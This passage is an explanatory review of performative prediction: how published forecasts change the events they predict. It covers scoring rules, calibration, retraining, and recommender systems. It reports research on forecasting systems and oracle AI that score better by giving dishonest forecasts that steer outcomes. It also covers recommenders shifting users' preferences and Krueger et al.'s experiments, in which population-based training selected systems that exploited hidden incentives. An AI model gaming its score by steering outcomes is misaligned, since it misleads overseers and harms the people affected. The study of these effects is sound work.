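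Palacio-Vera's own model is more encouraging in some cases. He divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing a road are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. The model assumes that everybody revises their expectations after a mistake. If a group has enough hermits, it settles into a stable pattern, and a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe her. If everybody is a tracker, a public forecast can be correct even when no private one could be, much as the analyst could choose between 0% and 100%. But the trackers must fully believe the forecast, so the main obstacle is the forecaster's credibility.

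### People who do the opposite

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven considers people who, unlike the regulator, want to prove a prediction wrong. He calls a person contrapredictive if they care more about falsifying a prediction than about any difference between their options.

Such a person doesn't have to hear the prediction. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent looks at a driver's record and refuses him collision cover. The driver can tell that the agent expects another serious accident, so he may drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong.

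Scriven accepted that announced predictions can fail in this way but did not think this very important, since a predictor can keep a prediction secret. His main argument is about someone who can work out the secret prediction. Suppose a predictor has information about a choice a man will make. The man has the same information, has time to work out everything it implies, and wants above all to avoid being predicted. If the information implied that he would choose one option, he would discover this and choose another. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none, and Scriven concluded that the choice is unpredictable in principle, even if the laws of nature are deterministic.

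It doesn't help the predictor to work out the prediction and then reverse it, a common response, because the man can work out the reversal too. Lewis and Richardson (1966) make this point in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* before offering a better reply. They call the man the avoider. The predictor has to calculate what the avoider will do, including the avoider's own calculations, and the avoider has to reproduce the predictor's. How much calculation each needs therefore depends on how much the other does. If each needs at least one step more than the other, for instance, they can't both finish.

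Scriven's argument assumes that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations, which Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise. Lewis and Richardson grant that for any given avoider there could be a predictor with enough computing power to predict him, and that for any given predictor there could be an avoider with enough computing power to escape prediction. It doesn't follow that both could have enough against each other. If the predictor finishes and the avoider doesn't, the prediction succeeds. One could rescue the argument by imagining an avoider who never has to stop calculating, but if the predictor never had to stop either, neither would ever finish. Lewis and Richardson also deny that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

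Their reply seems to work for secret predictions but not for published ones. An avoider who reads the forecast in a newspaper doesn't need to calculate anything. Even a very simple machine could read a forecast of whether its lamp will be on and then do the opposite. Any forecast of "on" or "off" announced to that machine would be wrong.

Probabilistic forecasts are harder to defeat than definite ones. Scriven thought a contrapredictive person could defeat them just as easily, by choosing from the first half of his options (100 − r)% of the time when the forecast says r%. But if r is 50, this makes the forecast correct. He could instead always choose from the first half when he reads "50%", but then his response jumps at that point. Any response that defeats every forecast must jump somewhere, because by the 1954 theorem a continuous response has a fixed point, where the forecast is correct.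 If he misreads the forecasts by even a slight random amount, his average response may become continuous again, and then some forecast would be correct on average.

### Calibration for any response

Randomness can also help the forecaster. In 1944 Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann returned to the problem of Holmes and Moriarty and solved it by having both men choose their stations at random. Perdomo uses random forecasts to answer Morgenstern's original question. He shows that a forecaster who sometimes chooses at random can achieve a demanding kind of calibration as long as outcomes stay within fixed limits. This holds for any response to the forecasts, even one that jumps, and the forecaster doesn't need to know the response.

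In his set-up, a forecaster sees some features x of a case, such as a patient's age and smoking history, and publishes a forecast p of heart disease. The forecast affects the patient's treatment and habits, and so the outcome y, but it can't change the patient's history. Perdomo calls the forecasts valid if

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in a chosen collection.

Here E is the average over cases, using the outcomes that the published forecasts produced, and ε is a small tolerance. Each test c weights the errors y − p. If the only test weights every error equally, the average forecast just has to match the average outcome. Perdomo interprets the standard that Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani used in this way. A test that counts only smokers requires the averages to match among smokers. Adding tests makes the standard stricter, and computer scientists call this stricter standard multicalibration.

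An equivalent definition for yes-or-no outcomes compares the forecaster's real record with a simulated one, in which the toss of a weighted coin replaces each real outcome. A forecast of 70%, for example, gets a coin with a 70% chance of heads. The forecasts are valid if a corresponding collection of tests cannot distinguish the real record from the simulated one.

Perdomo finds such forecasts by recasting the problem as a game that seems harder to solve. In each round, a learner announces a forecast, and an opponent who has seen it picks the outcome. Since the 1990s, mathematicians have developed methods that keep the learner calibrated over many rounds whatever the opponent does. These methods therefore also work when depositors, patients or regulators react to a forecast according to some response function.

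Perdomo illustrates this with an algorithm called K29, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. For each possible next forecast p, K29 computes S(p), the sum of its past errors weighted by how closely the earlier cases and forecasts resemble the new ones. A positive sum means its forecasts in similar situations have been too low, and a negative sum means they have been too high. If S(1) is zero or more, K29 forecasts 1. Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or less, it forecasts 0. In the remaining case, S(0) is positive and S(1) is negative, so the algorithm searches for a p at which S(p) is zero.

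Such a p exists by the intermediate value theorem, as in the 1954 proof. But now the world's response can have jumps, because only S has to be continuous, and the designer of the algorithm can ensure this by choosing suitable weights.

When a forecast makes S zero, no outcome can add to the errors already built up, so the errors accumulate slowly. For a single test with weights between −1 and 1, their total after n rounds is at most √n. After 10,000 rounds, it is at most 100, or an average of 0.01 per forecast.

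The regulator case shows how much depends on the choice of tests. Suppose the only test is whether the average forecast matches the frequency of failure. K29 first forecasts a 100% chance of failure, and the regulator rescues the bank. It then forecasts 0%, and the bank fails. K29 keeps alternating between the two, so the average forecast and the frequency of failure are both 50%, although every forecast is as wrong as it could be. K29 would fail a test that weights each error by the forecast, because the weighted errors average −0.5. If it has to pass that test as well, it can't keep alternating.

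The final step turns the game into a forecasting system. After n rounds, the forecaster keeps all n rules she used and picks one at random for each new case. Perdomo proves that the resulting system is very likely to be valid, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many rounds make the error about ten times smaller. The calculation isn't much slower than ordinary machine learning. The guarantee for new cases assumes that people keep responding in the same way, so it no longer holds if they come to distrust the forecaster.

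This is a strong answer to Morgenstern, but it depends on a lenient standard of correctness. K29's guarantees cover only tests that are continuous in the forecast, and such tests can't treat 50% and 50.1% very differently. Suppose that, in the regulator case, the analyst publishes these two forecasts equally often, and the bank fails after every forecast of 50% and survives after every forecast of 50.1%. The bank fails half the time, so anyone who rounds the forecasts to the nearest percentage point will find them almost perfectly calibrated, even though neither forecast is calibrated on its own.

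### Perfectly calibrated and uninformative

Perdomo himself doubts that calibration of this kind is worth having, and he constructs an example to show why. There are no features, and the event responds to the forecast as follows:

g(p) = p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and g(p) = p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5.

Every forecast is wrong by exactly one percentage point, so there is no fixed point. But suppose the forecaster publishes 0.5 half the time, and a number a tiny amount α above 0.5 the rest of the time. The chance of the event is 0.51 after the lower forecast and 0.49 + α after the higher one. Both the average chance and the average forecast are then 0.5 + α/2, so they match exactly. For any other continuous test, the mismatch is

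(0.01/2) × (c(0.5) − c(0.5 + α)),

which shrinks to nothing as α does. The forecaster can therefore satisfy every continuous test as closely as she likes.

Yet her forecasts are useless. She says about 50% every time and the event happens about half the time, so her expected squared error is about 0.25. That equals the variance of the outcomes, so her forecasts explain none of the variation. It is also the worst expected score any fixed forecast could get in this example. If she always said 0%, the event would happen only 1% of the time. She would be off by one percentage point instead of perfectly calibrated, but her expected squared error would fall to 0.01.

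A forecast of 0% doesn't explain any variation either, because it never changes. It scores well because it makes the event rare. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, Perdomo's calibrated forecaster is stable but not optimal, since another forecast would have given her a lower error.

Perdomo also remarks that such a predictor can look as if it had no influence. Events match its forecasts just as they would if the forecasts had merely described them, so an observer may conclude that "It's just a great predictor". His example shows that the predictor may not be great at all. It may also influence events, since the forecaster who says 50% could have made the event almost never happen by saying 0%.

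Morgenstern was therefore wrong to infer that a forecast must fail if it influences the outcome. It is equally wrong to infer from a forecast's success that it had no influence. When R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the analyst can publish a 50% chance of failure for one bank after another, and half will fail. A meteorologist who forecasts a 50% chance of rain on days when that is the true chance will have the same record. If both published 20% instead, the banks' chance of failure would drop to 32%, while the chance of rain would stay at 50%.

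## Two ways to be accurate: learning and steering

When R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the analyst can publish a 50% chance of failure and be exactly right. If she wants a good Brier score, though, 50% is the worst forecast she could publish. Her expected squared error is

R(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − R(p))p² = 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p).

Her expected error is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls to 0.20 at p = 0 or p = 1. If she publishes 100%, the bank fails with probability q = 80%, so her forecast is 20 points too high, which adds 0.04 to her expected error. But a failure with probability 80% is less uncertain than one with probability 50%, so the unavoidable part of the error, q(1 − q), falls from 0.25 to 0.16.

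The logarithmic rule doesn't fix this. Its penalty for giving 100% to something that doesn't happen is infinite, so she would avoid the extremes, but her best forecasts would still be about 17% and 83%. These would make the chance of failure about 30% or 70%.

The assumption that the forecaster can't influence the event fails here. John McCarthy made it explicit in 1956, and most work on scoring rules still relies on it, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). The second premise of the four-premise argument, that rewarding accuracy also rewards influence, is therefore true of this bank. It's less clear how generally this holds, and whether real forecasting systems respond to the reward.

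### Performative prediction

In 2020, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, developed the standard theory of models that change their own data. It replaces the fixed data source that most machine learning had assumed with a distribution map, D(θ). θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that appears once people use that model.

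A distribution map extends R from a single forecast to a whole model. It also allows people's features to change, not just their outcomes. Loan applicants, for example, may close some of their credit lines to get a lower risk score from a bank's model.

A stable model fits the data it produces at least as well as any other model would fit that same data. A performatively optimal model has the lowest expected error when each model is judged on the data it produces.

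Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model's forecast of heads is ½ + θX, and the true chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the coin. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

Suppose μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.3. When X is 1, the stable model forecasts about 64%, which equals the true chance. The optimal model forecasts 75%, although the true chance under that forecast is only 67.5%. This exaggeration lowers the expected squared error from about 0.230 to 0.225.

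Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining. They fit a model, release it, collect new data and fit it again. The main theorem of 2020 gives conditions under which this process settles on a single stable model. The loss, which is the measure of error, must curve upwards by at least some amount γ as the parameters move away from their best values. Its slope must also change smoothly with the data, at a rate of at most β. Finally, the data must not respond too strongly to the model. If ε now stands for the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters, the condition is

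ε < γ/β.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For a single forecast scored by squared error, γ and β are both 2, so this factor is ε. In the bank example ε is 0.6, which is why the analyst's corrections converged on 50%.

If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on real credit data, in which loan applicants changed features such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, but did not settle when they responded strongly.

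They also proved that stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond weakly to the predictions. But the bank responds so strongly that its stable forecast is 50% and its optimal forecasts are 0% and 100%, as far from 50% as a forecast can be.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, February 2026) surveys how the theory has developed since then. Optimal models are still usually much harder to find than stable ones. A company can check that a model is stable using only the data that model produces, but to check that it is optimal, the company has to know what data every alternative would produce. It can try to estimate the distribution map, but errors in the estimate carry over into its choice of model.

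Methods that improve a model step by step are guaranteed to find the optimum only if the expected error, including the model's effect on the data, forms a single bowl as the parameters vary. The bank's error curve does not meet this condition, because it is an upside-down bowl with the honest forecast at the top. Kehrenberg and colleagues also point out that, in the basic theory, people respond to each model as though it were the first. The theory would therefore not fit depositors who remember last year's false alarm.

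### Splitting the error

The distinction between learning and steering comes from comparing a new model, θ, with the model already in use, φ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the new model's expected error as

Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's error on the existing data, which the company can lower by learning. The bracket is the change in error when the new model produces its own data, and a negative value means steering has helped. The formula is true by definition because it only adds and subtracts the same quantity.

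Suppose the analyst has been publishing 50%, so half the banks fail. She considers publishing a higher number instead.

| New forecast | Error on the existing data | Change from steering | Error on its own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 60% | 0.260 | −0.012 | 0.248 |
| 80% | 0.340 | −0.108 | 0.232 |
| 100% | 0.500 | −0.300 | 0.200 |

A test on past data would reject the forecast of 100%, because its error there is 0.50, twice that of the 50% forecast. Once the analyst publishes the 100% forecast, however, 80% of the banks fail and its error drops to 0.20. Her forecast has become less honest and more banks are failing, but someone who saw only that her error fell from 0.25 to 0.20 might conclude that she had learned something about banks.

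The size of the steering term depends on the starting point. If she had been publishing 0%, only 20% of the banks would have failed, and a forecast of 100% would have had an error of 0.80 on those data. The steering term would then be −0.60, even though the forecast and its final error are the same. The term measures the effect of changing from one model to another, so it can't measure a model's total influence.

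### When influence improves the score

The bank is a fairly extreme case. Let a be the number of points by which the chance of failure rises for each point added to the forecast. If the honest forecast is 50%, moving away from it by d changes the expected squared error by

(1 − 2a)d².

Exaggerating therefore improves the score only if a is above 0.5. In the bank example a is 0.6, but if depositors were a little calmer and a were 0.4, the honest forecast would score best.

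When the honest forecast isn't 50%, even a weak influence makes some dishonesty worthwhile. Suppose R(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p, so the only honest forecast is 30%. The analyst does best by publishing about 23%, which lowers the chance of failure to about 29%. Her expected error falls only slightly, from 0.210 to 0.207.

A forecaster's influence can make its score worse. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives the example of a hospital that predicts which discharged patients will soon have to return. Staff follow up with the high-risk patients, and if this keeps them well, the predictions look wrong.

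Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of returning to the hospital without follow-up and a 50% chance with it. The hospital follows up with anyone whose predicted risk is above 60%. A forecast of 80% triggers follow-up and has an expected squared error of 0.34. A forecast of 60% doesn't trigger it and has an expected error of 0.20. Every forecast above 60% has an expected error of more than 0.25, so a system that chose forecasts only to maximize its reward for accuracy would withhold the warning and leave the patient at higher risk.

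Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, call accuracy "a paradoxical notion" when predictions determine who gets help. They note that a loss function can also encode which outcomes people want. A hospital could penalize readmissions as well as forecasting errors. But Fybish and Susnjak report the philosopher Donal Khosrowi's warning that letting values shape a model can undermine its credibility. Khosrowi is also unhappy with the opposite policy of always correcting for a model's influence, because that may give up the good the model could do.

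### Looking for a better scoring rule

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked whether a different scoring rule could remove the incentive to be dishonest. They call a forecast honest if it is a fixed point. They were interested in oracle AI, a proposed kind of system that makes forecasts but does not pursue goals of its own.

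A scoring rule is strictly proper if, when forecasts have no effect, every dishonest forecast has a worse expected score than the honest one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any such rule, there is some response function with exactly one fixed point and another forecast that scores better than that fixed point. This holds even if a change in the forecast always produces a smaller change in the outcome.

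They also show that such cases are typical. If the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability is zero that any forecast strictly between the extremes is both honest and optimal. A bank with an honest forecast of exactly 50% and a mild response is a rare exception.

Under the Brier score, there is a limit to how dishonest the best forecast can be. For a yes-or-no event, it differs from the resulting probability by at most a times the forecast's distance from 50%, where a is now the steepest slope of the response in either direction. In the example with an honest forecast of 30%, this limit is 0.2 × 26.7, or about 5.3 percentage points, and the best forecast is off by exactly that amount.

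A designer who knows how strongly a yes-or-no event can respond to a forecast can choose a scoring rule that brings the forecaster as close to honesty as she likes, but the rule must make errors matter vastly more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. They prove that every rule that achieves this result has the same defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee near-perfect honesty, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence when that influence is small.

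They also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and random linear responses. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, about the error produced by moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Real responses aren't random like this, so the figure is weak evidence of how far off an actual forecaster would be.

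Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had earlier found a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in a model with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this does not contradict their more general results, because Chan's model covers only yes-or-no events and particular kinds of response.

### What scores reward and what training produces

These results show which forecasts would score best. A system trained with a scoring rule does not necessarily optimize for the best score, and it may have no way to learn that influencing the outcome would raise its score.

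Large language models are a good example. In their basic training, they adjust their predictions of the next piece of text to improve a logarithmic score. People have already written that text, and the model's predictions during training can't change it, so the model can lower its error only by learning.

Retraining on new data is different because the earlier model has affected those data, but each round still treats them as given. Suppose a company's model starts by publishing a 20% chance of failure for the bank with R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. Its expected squared error is 0.232. As the company retrains the model, the forecast rises towards 50%, where it matches the bank's actual chance of failure, but the expected squared error rises towards 0.25.

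Oesterheld and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about repeated gradient descent, which adjusts a forecast in small steps to fit the latest outcomes. Under suitable conditions, the forecast reaches a fixed point. If there are several fixed points, which one it reaches depends on circumstances such as the starting forecast, and the method doesn't search for the one with the best score. For that reason, they think a system trained this way could be safer.

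A retrained forecast could still do harm through its influence, even though the training did not reward influence. In the earlier example where depositors panic at strong warnings, a forecast that starts at 51% ends up at 100% after retraining, and the bank is certain to fail.

This is a serious objection to the second premise if the premise is meant to predict what AI systems will do, but it doesn't affect the mathematical claim about scores. A system can exploit its influence only if some process, such as trial and error on live users or a company's choice between released models, compares the results of different forecasts.

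### Changing behaviour to match the forecast

A company could also set up that comparison on purpose. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, imagine a ride-sharing platform that wants to sell predictions of drivers' risk to an insurer. It measures risk by how often a driver uses the app while driving. The platform predicts this for a sample of drivers a week ahead, then sends them more or fewer notifications during that week to push their behaviour towards the predictions. The insurer decides whether to buy more predictions based on how accurate these were.

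An algorithm could push drivers toward their predicted behaviour through reinforcement learning, which tries out actions and repeats those that earn a reward. It would be rewarded for narrowing the gap between a driver's behaviour and the prediction. Shmueli and Tafti say a team might set up such a reward maliciously, short-sightedly or by mistake.

Their formal argument starts from the usual way of dividing up expected squared error for people with the same features:

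error = σ² + b² + v.

Here σ² is the random variation in behaviour, b is the average amount by which behaviour exceeds the prediction, and v is the instability that comes from training the model on limited data. If the platform changes behaviour by an average amount c, the error becomes

σ′² + (c + b)² + v,

where σ′² is the variation in the modified behaviour.

Suppose drivers would use the app 24 times a week on average but the model predicts 30. Then b is −6, and its square adds 36 to the error. If notifications raise the average by six uses, this part of the error disappears. Any increase of less than 12 reduces it, and an increase of more than 12 makes it worse. The platform can also reduce the variation by encouraging only the drivers who are below their predicted use. Steering drivers in these ways can't reduce v, so it works less well for a model trained on little data.

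The insurer wanted to find safe drivers, but the platform has made the drivers with high predicted risk more dangerous. The accuracy the insurer paid for will probably disappear when the notifications stop. Shmueli and Tafti think an ordinary randomised test probably wouldn't reveal the manipulation. If the insurer divides drivers into two random groups to compare two products, both groups will contain about the same share of manipulated drivers, so the difference between them will look normal.

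By Anscombe's test, the platform is no longer just forecasting, because it changes the drivers' behaviour when that behaviour differs from the prediction. Shmueli and Tafti say they offer no new evidence that platforms do this. They show that it is possible and that a seller of predictions would have a motive. Platforms do use reinforcement learning for recommendations and notifications, but usually to increase clicks or use rather than to make old predictions come true.

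### Do recommendation systems make people predictable?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that social media algorithms designed to maximise clicks learn to change users' preferences to make the users more predictable, which makes it easier to show them things they will click on. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, and he blamed such algorithms for helping to revive fascism.

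Maximising clicks differs from maximising predictability. A user who clicks on 10% of what she sees and one who clicks on 90% are equally predictable by the Brier score, with an expected error of 0.09 if the platform knows their rates, but the second produces nine times as many clicks. Optimising for clicks therefore rewards getting people to click more, and it rewards making them predictable only if that increases clicks.

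Clicks are usually a means to another goal. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) explains that platforms choose items by the predicted chance that a user will click, reply or share because this keeps people coming back. In experiments, users whose feeds were ranked this way kept using the platforms more than users with unranked feeds.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepts Russell's argument in principle but doubts that it described the algorithms of the time. The post suggests that changing what people want is hard, and that doing so would gain little compared with showing them what they already like. Telling someone about a new channel may make their next clicks easier to predict without changing their tastes.

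Early support for the idea came mostly from simulations. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) found that when simulated recommenders learned from behaviour they had already influenced, users became more alike without being better served. In the mathematical model of *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), people's tastes move towards content they already lean towards. In this model, a system can do almost as well as possible with one user by finding any item she already leans towards and recommending it repeatedly. It hardly needs to learn about her tastes because she comes to like the item.

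Russell also worked on the question with Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell at Berkeley. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, reports that they found some recommender systems try to manipulate users' preferences and moods. They tested this on simulated users and proposed a way for companies to choose algorithms that keep preferences closer to how they would develop naturally.

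*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) tested the theory on Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. It estimated how hard it is for users to change their preferences, a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, and found that this rose significantly over the period. The result fits Russell's claim but is weak evidence for it. The analysis covered only users who had changed their preferences according to the same measure, and it had no non-commercial system for comparison. Amazon's customers and catalogue also changed enormously over those 20 years. Finally, a reader's next purchase is not necessarily easy to predict just because their tastes are hard to change.

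Randomised experiments give better evidence of influence, but they have mostly measured effects other than predictability. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one in which Liang and Willemsen followed four groups of Spotify users for six weeks and found some lasting change in their listening profiles. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that Twitter's ranking showed people more angry and hostile political content than a chronological feed did. Users said this content made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked. A feed could have these effects without making anyone more predictable.

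Evidence on the related ideas of filter bubbles and rabbit holes is also mixed, according to *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023), which notes that almost every paper seems to define the terms differently.

A more direct test would be to randomly assign people to a personalised or a chronological feed for several months. Researchers could then show both groups the same new items and, using equally good data on each group, compare how well they can predict the two groups' choices. If Russell is right, the personalised-feed group should be easier to predict.

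## The invisible hand, and market prices as forecasts

The companies that run personalised feeds may have wanted only clicks. If the feeds do make people easier to predict, that may be a side effect nobody noticed. More generally, the third premise of the four-premise argument is that forecasts can come to shape events without anyone intending it. This premise is modelled on Adam Smith's invisible hand.

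### What Smith wrote

Smith used the phrase "invisible hand" only three times in his surviving works. One use is in an essay on the history of astronomy, published in 1795, after his death. He wrote that people in early societies attributed thunder, storms and other irregular events to the gods, but didn't see "the invisible hand of Jupiter" in ordinary events such as fire burning or heavy objects falling. In this passage, the phrase describes people's mistaken belief that a god causes irregular events.

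*The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) uses the invisible hand in an argument about wealth. A rich landlord can't eat much more than a poor man, so most of his harvest goes to feed the people who supply his luxuries. Smith thought landlords therefore distribute food almost as evenly as if everyone owned an equal share of the land, without intending or knowing it.

The invisible hand appears in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) in a chapter against restricting imports. A merchant prefers to invest at home, where he can keep an eye on his money, and he picks the industry that promises the most profit. This raises the nation's income, and an invisible hand leads him "to promote an end which was no part of his intention". Smith said that this frequently does more good than a deliberate attempt to help, but not that it always does. Elsewhere in the book he accused merchants of conspiring to raise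 prices.

Twentieth-century economists turned the remark into a general principle. Paul Samuelson taught it to generations of students as a claim about competition, through his 1948 textbook. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu separately proved a precise version, now called the first welfare theorem. Under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches a state in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. One condition is that every buyer and seller takes prices as given, because none is large enough to move them. The proof that honesty gives the best expected score under a proper scoring rule has a similar condition, that the forecaster can't affect the outcome, and either result can fail when its condition isn't met.

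### Patterns that nobody aimed at

The philosopher Robert Nozick borrowed Smith's phrase for explanations that show how a pattern that looks designed can arise from the actions of people who don't have it in mind. Nozick (1994), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, stresses that the notion is descriptive, so a pattern that arises this way need not be good.

He describes two mechanisms. One is an equilibrium process, in which each part adjusts to its surroundings and so changes the surroundings of other parts. His examples include the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which Curren (1987) sets out in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*. Along a street of 70 houses, 35 black and 35 white residents live in random order. Each wants only to avoid being in a racial minority among their own house and the four nearest on each side. Anyone who is dissatisfied moves to the nearest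 spot where they would not be in a minority. After two rounds of moves, everyone is satisfied and the street consists of six segregated clusters, although nobody wanted segregation.

The other mechanism is filtering, which eliminates whatever doesn't fit a pattern. In natural selection, for example, a population can change without any animal adjusting, because the animals that happen to be better suited leave more offspring. Both mechanisms matter for forecasting. Traders who respond to one another's prices take part in an equilibrium process, and a company that keeps its most accurate models applies a filter.

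Edna Ullmann-Margalit drew a similar distinction in 1978. According to Curren, her "aggregate" mechanism explains how a pattern arises from many people's separate actions. Her "functional-evolutionary" mechanism explains why a pattern lasts: societies keep the institutions that serve them well. In an example from Merton, the Hopi people's rain ceremonies may have survived because they brought a scattered group together. Curren doubts that this second kind of explanation works for societies. The doubt seems much weaker for forecasting models, since companies do copy some models and discard others according to their scores.

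Philosophers disagree about whether an invisible-hand explanation requires that the people involved neither foresee nor intend the outcome. Ullmann-Margalit assumed that it does. Curren finds this too strict, because a beet farmer might foresee the market price of beets, and even try to bring it about, without having any effect on it. He suggests that the explanation requires only that no person or group at once has the power to produce the outcome, tries to produce it and foresees that it will happen.

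Tieffenbach (2013), in *Invisible-hand explanations*, relaxes the requirement in another way. Her example is the account of the end of slavery given by John Millar, a follower of Smith. As estates grew, slaves lived further from their masters and became harder to supervise. Eventually it cost the owners less to pay workers than to coerce them. Tieffenbach argues that this would still be an invisible-hand explanation if the owners had foreseen the end of slavery, as long as that wasn't why they paid wages. She even allows people to aim at the outcome, provided they regard it as the sum of their individual actions and not as something they do together.

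In Merton's bank run, many depositors could presumably see by Thursday that the queue would close the bank. Under Ullmann-Margalit's definition, the run would stop being an invisible-hand process once they noticed, but under Curren's and Tieffenbach's it would still be one, because no single depositor could close the bank and the depositors weren't acting as a group. The broader definitions are more useful for studying forecasts, since forecasters often know that people will react to their forecasts. But those definitions also make the third premise easier to satisfy, so "without intent" shouldn't be read as "without knowledge".

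### Keeping the forecasters that turn out right

A calculation shows how a filter could favour influence. Suppose banks respond to forecasts as in the earlier example, where R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, but nobody at a ratings company knows this. The company has a cautious model that always forecasts 50% and an alarmist one that always forecasts 100%. It tests each on a separate group of 100 banks, publishes the forecasts and keeps the model with the better Brier score.

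The expected scores are 0.25 for the cautious model and 0.20 for the alarmist one, as before, and the alarmist model has about an 87% chance of winning. The company will probably keep it, believing that this model contains more information about banks.

The alarmist model would almost certainly have lost if the company had tested both models on the same banks and published only the cautious forecasts. The filter favors influential models only if each model is scored on outcomes that its own forecasts helped to produce.

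Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this idea on machine learning systems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own data. They call an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the system behaves as though the incentive weren't there. They wanted to know whether an apparently harmless change in the training method could reveal it.

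In one test, a system had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best honest prediction for both was zero. But if the system predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first would be exactly zero on the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest predictions produce an expected total squared error of 2 per round. A system that always predicts zero for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second reduces this to about 1.25, because its slightly worse predictions of the second number make the first easy to predict.

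Another test was a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which a system plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point in the current round but loses a full point in the next. Krueger and colleagues trained the system to maximise only its current reward, so they expected it to defect every time. If it cooperated, it was responding to the hidden incentive to increase its future reward.

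With ordinary step-by-step training, the systems nearly always behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method for finding good settings, such as how fast a system learns. It trains many systems side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies from the best 20%. With large populations, the systems often exploited the hidden incentive in both tests, even though the reward hadn't changed and nobody had told them to plan ahead. A system that happened to cooperate or to make the odd prediction did better later, so the method copied it.

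Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement. They occurred even when replacement happened after every round, which left no system time to benefit from its investment before selection. Krueger and colleagues suggest that these failures arose because a system that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to have a higher reward at the moment of selection. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, failed in a similar way without any population. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

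They also built a simulated news service. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users came back more often when the top article matched their interests. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also caused larger changes in users' interests and faster changes in the mix of users. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests a system has to be fairly good before it can respond to this incentive.

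They tried to fix this by moving each system to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another system got the benefit of its manipulation. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two simple tests, except in small populations with constant replacement, where cooperation still reached 20%. It didn't work in the news simulation. It also wouldn't help with the ratings company's banks, where a forecast affects its own outcome before anyone could swap the models.

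The experiments show that a filter can select for influence even when the reward doesn't encourage it and the designers don't intend it, as the third premise requires. They don't show how often this happens in real products, because they used tiny systems in invented worlds, and Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of influence into each one.

### Training on a fixed archive

The main objection is that a model has nothing to influence in most predictive training. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes makes this point in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, where he calls guessing something that has already happened "postdiction". Language models learn from text that people have already written, so their basic training is postdiction.

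With a fixed archive, filtering also can't select a model for its influence on what it predicts. A company could train a thousand models on the same archive and keep the one that best predicts held-out documents. That model might be better at predicting or just lucky, but its guesses couldn't have changed the documents. So the third premise requires the effects of a model's forecasts to feed back into its training or into the company's choice of model.

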